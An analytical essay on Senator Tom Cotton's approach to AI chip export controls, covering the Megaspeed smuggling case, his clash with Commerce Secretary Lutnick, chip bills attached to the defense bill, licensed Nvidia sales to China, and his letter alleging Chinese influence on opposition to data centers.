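On October 13, 2025, Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, including its ownership and its ties to American chip companies. He based his letter on a New York Times report published four days earlier. In the footnoted version (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2025), he described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and said it had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips. He also wrote that its offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty,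 that its chief executive lived in Shanghai, and that US officials had found some of the chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

Commerce had in fact been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Cotton's letter brought political attention to the case but did not start it.

Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

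Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. Huang said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The 50,000 chips may have gone to China or may have been in warehouses all along. Regular location checks would have helped, because quick responses from Malaysia would have cleared Megaspeed and thousands of missing responses would have raised the alarm much sooner, although chips still in their boxes cannot respond to such checks.

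Megaspeed's known business was renting chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was legal if Megaspeed really was Singaporean. Grunewald doubts that it was, because Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money with the Malaysian business as collateral, and Megaspeed's owners and executives have close ties to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found a web of owners who may have Chinese ties. If the true parent company was in China, even the rentals broke the rules. Cotton's request to look into Megaspeed's ownership was therefore a good one, and a check of the chips' location could not have shown who owned the company.

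The case became a national scandal on October 29, 2026, when the New York Times reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of being a Chinese spy and steering chips to China. The Times also reported that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (they are not related). He later confirmed the relationship, resigned, and returned to his job on November 23 with President Trump's support. ChinaTechNews's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said she had left in August 2025 and that its business was legitimate, and that Beijing called the spying claim a "smear". She has not commented since the affair became public.

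The more important question for export controls is whether Nvidia's relationship with a large customer weakened Nvidia's own checks or the government's. Grunewald reports that after Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia so far, according to VoteWiser's *Tom Cotton says Howard Lutnick must answer questions on Nvidia probe*.

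### The dispute with Lutnick

On November 20 The Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Cotton accused Lutnick and his deputies of ignoring his warnings for more than a year. If Lutnick wanted his support, Cotton said, "perhaps he should have responded to my many letters". *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips Smuggled to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports Cotton's charge that Commerce kept Megaspeed off its trade blacklist and delayed tighter controls partly to avoid complicating trade talks with Beijing.

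Cotton did not ask for Lutnick's resignation, but he advised Trump to name a successor quickly if Trump lost confidence in Lutnick, so that Republicans could confirm one before Democrats took over the Senate in January. Trump said he still backed Lutnick.

Three days later, more than 13 months after Cotton's letter, BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List and will by default refuse licenses to supply them. The delay supports his complaint that Commerce was slow, but it does not show why. Investigators sometimes delay a public penalty to protect a criminal case, and Cotton has published no evidence that trade talks caused the delay.

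Cotton said on November 25 that he had "warned the administration from the start" about both smuggling and remote access, in a statement quoted in Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Says ‘Congress Has Much to Investigate’* (2026). The record supports his claim about smuggling. His two October 2025 letters and his March 2026 letter do not mention remote access, though he may have raised it elsewhere.

In a CNBC interview on December 3, Cotton was asked whether he would pursue the matter even if it led into the Trump administration, and he answered, "Yeah, without question" (Nash, 2026, *‘Wow!’ CNBC’s Joe Kernen Floored*). He also argued that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not be indispensable to the company and not know who its customers were or how they used its chips. That may be a good reason to question Huang under oath, but many capable executives do not know what a particular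 customer does.

Cotton was more careful about the Commerce Department on CBS's *60 Minutes* on December 6. He said "something went badly wrong" inside the department but that he did not want to "jump to conclusions" about what had happened, according to Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Warns Commerce Chief Howard Lutnick* (2026). Four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm told CBS that dozens of investigations into suspected Nvidia chip transfers had stalled. Lutnick's spokesman called claims that he had interfered in cases "completely false". Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

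### The annual defense bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, so sponsors often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators were preparing in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. The Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China".

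By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which Cotton sits, had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Opponents wanted the chip measures left out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt warned that the measures could harm the American chip industry.

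Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on December 3. His committee handles export controls. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December, and negotiators were expected to release the final defense bill that month. If they adopt the House committee's one-year deadline and Trump signs the bill before the new year, Commerce will have until late 2027 to require the first checks.

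## Why Cotton favors export controls over other AI policies

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Cotton put his name to four bills on chip exports, beginning with the Chip Security Act. In his letters and press releases about them, he gives reasons for controlling chips but does not rank export controls against other AI policies. His preference for export controls is inferred from where he has spent his effort. He comes closest to a direct comparison when he puts security ahead of chip sales where the two conflict, and when he accepts rules for data centers but not a foreign campaign against them.

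### His reasons

Cotton favors export controls because they give the United States leverage over China. In his resolution with Coons, he claimed a clear American lead only in computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withhold chips from China by refusing export licenses, while the government has no similar control over China's engineers or power stations.

Cotton also thinks American chips are helping China compete. In an October 2025 letter on Malaysia, which his office released, he wrote that diversion "propels the growth of China's domestic AI industry". If so, denying China the chips would slow its AI companies. It would not necessarily slow American companies, which could keep buying chips and might even get more when supplies are short. Nvidia and AMD would lose sales.

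Cotton still wants American chips sold abroad. In the week he introduced the Chip Security Act, the Trump administration confirmed that it would drop President Biden's worldwide licensing system, which capped chip sales to all but 18 allies and partners. The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports* quoted him as saying that wider access "can't come at the cost of our national security". By March 2026, he was arguing in a letter from his office that the United States had to "export chips at scale" so that other countries would build their data centers on American technology.

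That combination is awkward in Malaysia, which Cotton called both a "high-risk transshipment point" and a promising market in the October letter. He relies on location checks to reconcile the two, but much of the industry thinks the checks would make them harder to reconcile. According to Roll Call, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a September 2026 letter warning congressional leaders that his bill would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted".

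### How few chips China makes

Export controls give the United States leverage only if China cannot make enough good chips itself. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited estimates of 2026 production by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, the institute put American production at about 6.89 million and that of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, at 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent as much computing power.

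The ratio between those figures ranges from 43 to 111. The resolution with Coons puts it at 43 to 120, so the two estimates may well share a source and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, gave different numbers in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reported that he expected 200,000 Huawei processors that year, against more than 14 million that American companies planned to deploy. His lower figure assumed that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make no more than it had the year before. Neither figure adjusts for quality, and doing so would widen the gap. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's, and that the chip Huawei launched in 2026 still lags one Nvidia released in 2022.

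Feith and Moolenaar both want tighter controls, but the gap they describe is so large that the United States would be far ahead even if their estimates were badly wrong. A better reason for doubt is that the gap could narrow. Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking machinery from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from the overseas factories of American firms. He thinks this may be the most important export-control issue. Cotton has also asked for limits on the machinery, but his four bills concern finished chips.

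### The case for selling to China

The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, has fast memory that makes it useful for running trained models. After the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and relented in July, a group of Democratic senators called the reversal "an abrupt departure", according to Combs (2025) in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia called such criticism "misguided" and inconsistent with the White House's own AI plan.

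Nvidia told investors that renewed access to China could bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, according to Cryptocap's *US Democrat senators attack Trump approval of Nvidia’s H200 chip sales*. The company also argues that Chinese developers who learn to work with its chips and software will keep using them, and that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a market without American competition.

The administration came to agree with much of this. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*). His AI adviser, David Sacks, had backed challenging Huawei in its home market. Some Republicans in Congress argued that China would rely on a second-tier chip it could not make, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Even Huizenga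 said he appreciated the rule allowing the sales, with reservations.

Under the terms, Chinese customers could buy no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and the government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Applicants also had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers.

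In response to the argument about Chinese chipmakers, Feith says China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls to spur it. Selling chips to China would therefore not stop Beijing from building its own industry. He adds that market share in China is the wrong measure of success, because Chinese companies could use the chips to build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. I find this mostly persuasive as an answer to Nvidia but less reassuring for Cotton, because if China tends to master the industries it cares about, export controls may only delay it.

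The dependence argument also holds only if China buys American chips. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Feith suggests this may be because some officials in Beijing want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others are holding out for Nvidia's Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling or remote access.

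### Cotton's response to the approvals

In May 2025, while the H20 ban was in force, Cotton posted a warning to chip companies, naming Nvidia. He wrote that keeping advanced chips from China "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". He added that anyone who broke the law to get around export controls would be "held accountable", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Will Be 'Held Accountable' for AI Chip Exports to China*. The warning applied to illegal sales, so it did not cover the H20s and H200s that the government later licensed.

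If Cotton publicly criticized either approval, the criticism drew little attention. Most of his party was just as quiet. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that China hawks had largely stopped short of challenging Trump over chip sales, and Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) described growing Republican unease in private. Cotton worked through three bills instead:

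- **The GAIN AI Act.** He endorsed it in September 2025, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025), and was an original co-sponsor of U.S. Congress' *S. 3150* (2025) on November 6. A company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to China would have to certify that American buyers had priority.
- **The SAFE Chips Act.** He co-sponsored it on December 4, 2025. Commerce would have to refuse licenses for advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for at least 30 months.
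- **The AI OVERWATCH Act.** He co-sponsored it in late April 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It would put limits on the most capable chips into law and make Commerce notify Congress before it approved sensitive licenses.

The GAIN AI Act comes closest to the idea that export controls can help American AI companies. It would put American buyers first without banning sales to China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that the bill's certification requirement would apply to about two dozen countries and could damage the global market for American chips, which Cotton wants to expand.

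SAFE Chips is the strictest of the three, but it would not have covered the H20. U.S. Congress' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) covers chips with a memory speed of 4,100 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20's is about 4,000. It also covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, and the H200's is nearly 16,000. Cotton was evidently willing to accept H20 sales in order to stop sales of better chips.

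In the press release *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025), Cotton said the bill would "codify current administration policy". Four days later, Trump changed that policy by approving H200 exports, so the bill Cotton had presented as support for the president would now restrain him. Cotton joined OVERWATCH more than four months after the approval, so he was still willing to limit Trump's discretion.

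SAFE Chips would also have closed a serious gap by covering any buyer whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. Feith says that when the administration stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide rules in May 2025, it apparently left Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia free to buy Blackwell servers. BIS did not publicly clarify that these subsidiaries needed a license until May 31, 2026.

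### Approved chips and delivered chips

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license records that are normally confidential, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). From December 2025 to May 11, 2026, the period the records cover, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

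Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each got approval for 150,000 chips, including those for their subsidiaries. Alibaba got 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the total. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

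EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that BIS marked these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026, less than 5 percent of the approved total, although his estimate leaves out AMD's chips. Nvidia reportedly said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, far short of tens of billions of dollars a year.

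Licensed H200 sales have so far done little to strengthen Chinese AI or enrich Nvidia, but the approvals could still matter a great deal. If Beijing changed its mind about buying, Cotton's fear would be well founded. Assuming four H200s match one B300, 879,868 H200s would equal about 220,000 B300s, more than the Institute for Progress's highest estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026.

He told The Wall Street Journal in November that "we need to catalog the damage that's been done", as Faisal reported. It is unclear whether he meant the licensed sales, the smuggling or both.

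### Data centers and the June 2026 letter

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont favors a very different policy, slowing AI down. In March 2026 he announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on regulating AI. Cotton regards opposition to data centers partly as an intelligence problem. On June 10, 2026, he asked Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, to investigate what he called a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was trying to manipulate American policy and opinion on data centers.

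In *Cotton to DOJ* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), Cotton says that a group of US nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai, have opposed American AI infrastructure for years and that the Chinese government is their "ultimate paymaster". He also says foreign-funded charities have reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, with a significant portion going to groups that campaign against data centers. He objects that Sanders hosted a panel on the "existential threat of AI" at which two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates".

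The Washington Times (2026) traced part of the letter to a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-bitcoin think tank. The report found that Chinese and Russian state media had campaigned against American data centers and export controls, and that Singham's network had worked with Chinese state outlets. Congressional investigators have said that Singham has close ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Close ties do not establish that Beijing pays for the network, and Cotton cites only "various investigations" for that claim.

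The $2 billion is harder to interpret because Cotton does not say how much of it went to groups fighting data centers, or how much came from China rather than other countries.

OpenAI published better evidence of a covert campaign on the day of Cotton's letter. It had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from China, that produced social media comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it builds data centers, but its claim was modest. It called the operation significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion" but because it showed Chinese operators testing such messages. Cotton himself grants that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, which they can hold without Chinese influence.

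The panel is the weakest of Cotton's examples. Sanders held it openly at the Capitol in April. One of the Chinese speakers, Zeng Yi, advises China's science ministry, so "affiliate" is a fair description. The other, Xue Lan, is a professor at Tsinghua University, which Cotton says hosts defense laboratories. That may justify treating a speaker's views with caution, but it is not evidence of a covert operation against data centers. Sanders said at the event that preventing a "cataclysmic development" requires cooperation between countries.

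### The argument that racing is the danger

In the letter, Cotton objects to who the speakers were but does not answer their argument that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at every task, without knowing how to control it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, compared this to "summoning an alien species", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He thought AI companies could build one within five years. If he is right, it matters much less which country wins, because neither would control the result. Competition also increases the danger, because a company that stops to test its system risks falling behind.

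Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made a version of this argument that should be easier for Cotton to accept. He testified to the House China committee that there are two races. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wants the United States to win it, partly by keeping American technology from the Chinese military. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

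Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied to Sanders before the panel that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". A related, more practical objection is that if American companies paused alone, Chinese companies would overtake them. This is a strong objection to a moratorium on American data centers. It does not apply to a treaty that binds both countries, though such a treaty would need inspections that Beijing might refuse or evade.

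Export controls could also help with caution. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system without losing its lead, which a country only three months ahead can't do. A treaty would also need a way to find and count chips, and Cotton's location checks might be a start. But a lead only helps with caution if the leading country is willing to use it to slow down, and Cotton and Coons wrote in their resolution only about achieving and maintaining dominance. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their Beijing summit in spring 2026, so limited talks with China are not just an idea of the left.

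### Regulation at home

Cotton does not always treat the race with China as a reason to leave AI companies unregulated. He is one of 12 co-sponsors of the GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors and ban chatbots that produce sexually explicit content for them. In *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) judged it the most likely of the current AI bills to become law. He objected that companies would have to freeze every user's account until the user proved their age, perhaps with a government ID or a face scan. By co-sponsoring the bill, Cotton accepted this burden on American AI companies.

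Cotton also joined the majority in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. Such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of any one senator's views, but it means he did not insist on blocking state laws for the sake of the race with China.

Neither the vote nor the bill deals with how companies build their most powerful models. Another Hawley bill would, by requiring developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Nicastro lists Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as its co-sponsor, not Cotton. Feith argues that light regulation at home is consistent with strict export controls, since the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union in the name of free enterprise. Cotton's record broadly fits that view, except on protecting children.

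Data centers are a harder case for Cotton because limits on their electricity or water use could delay construction, and the United States needs the centers to turn its lead in chips into better models. In the June letter he called for "common sense regulations and legislation" to protect communities from the effects of data centers, but he proposed no particular rule.
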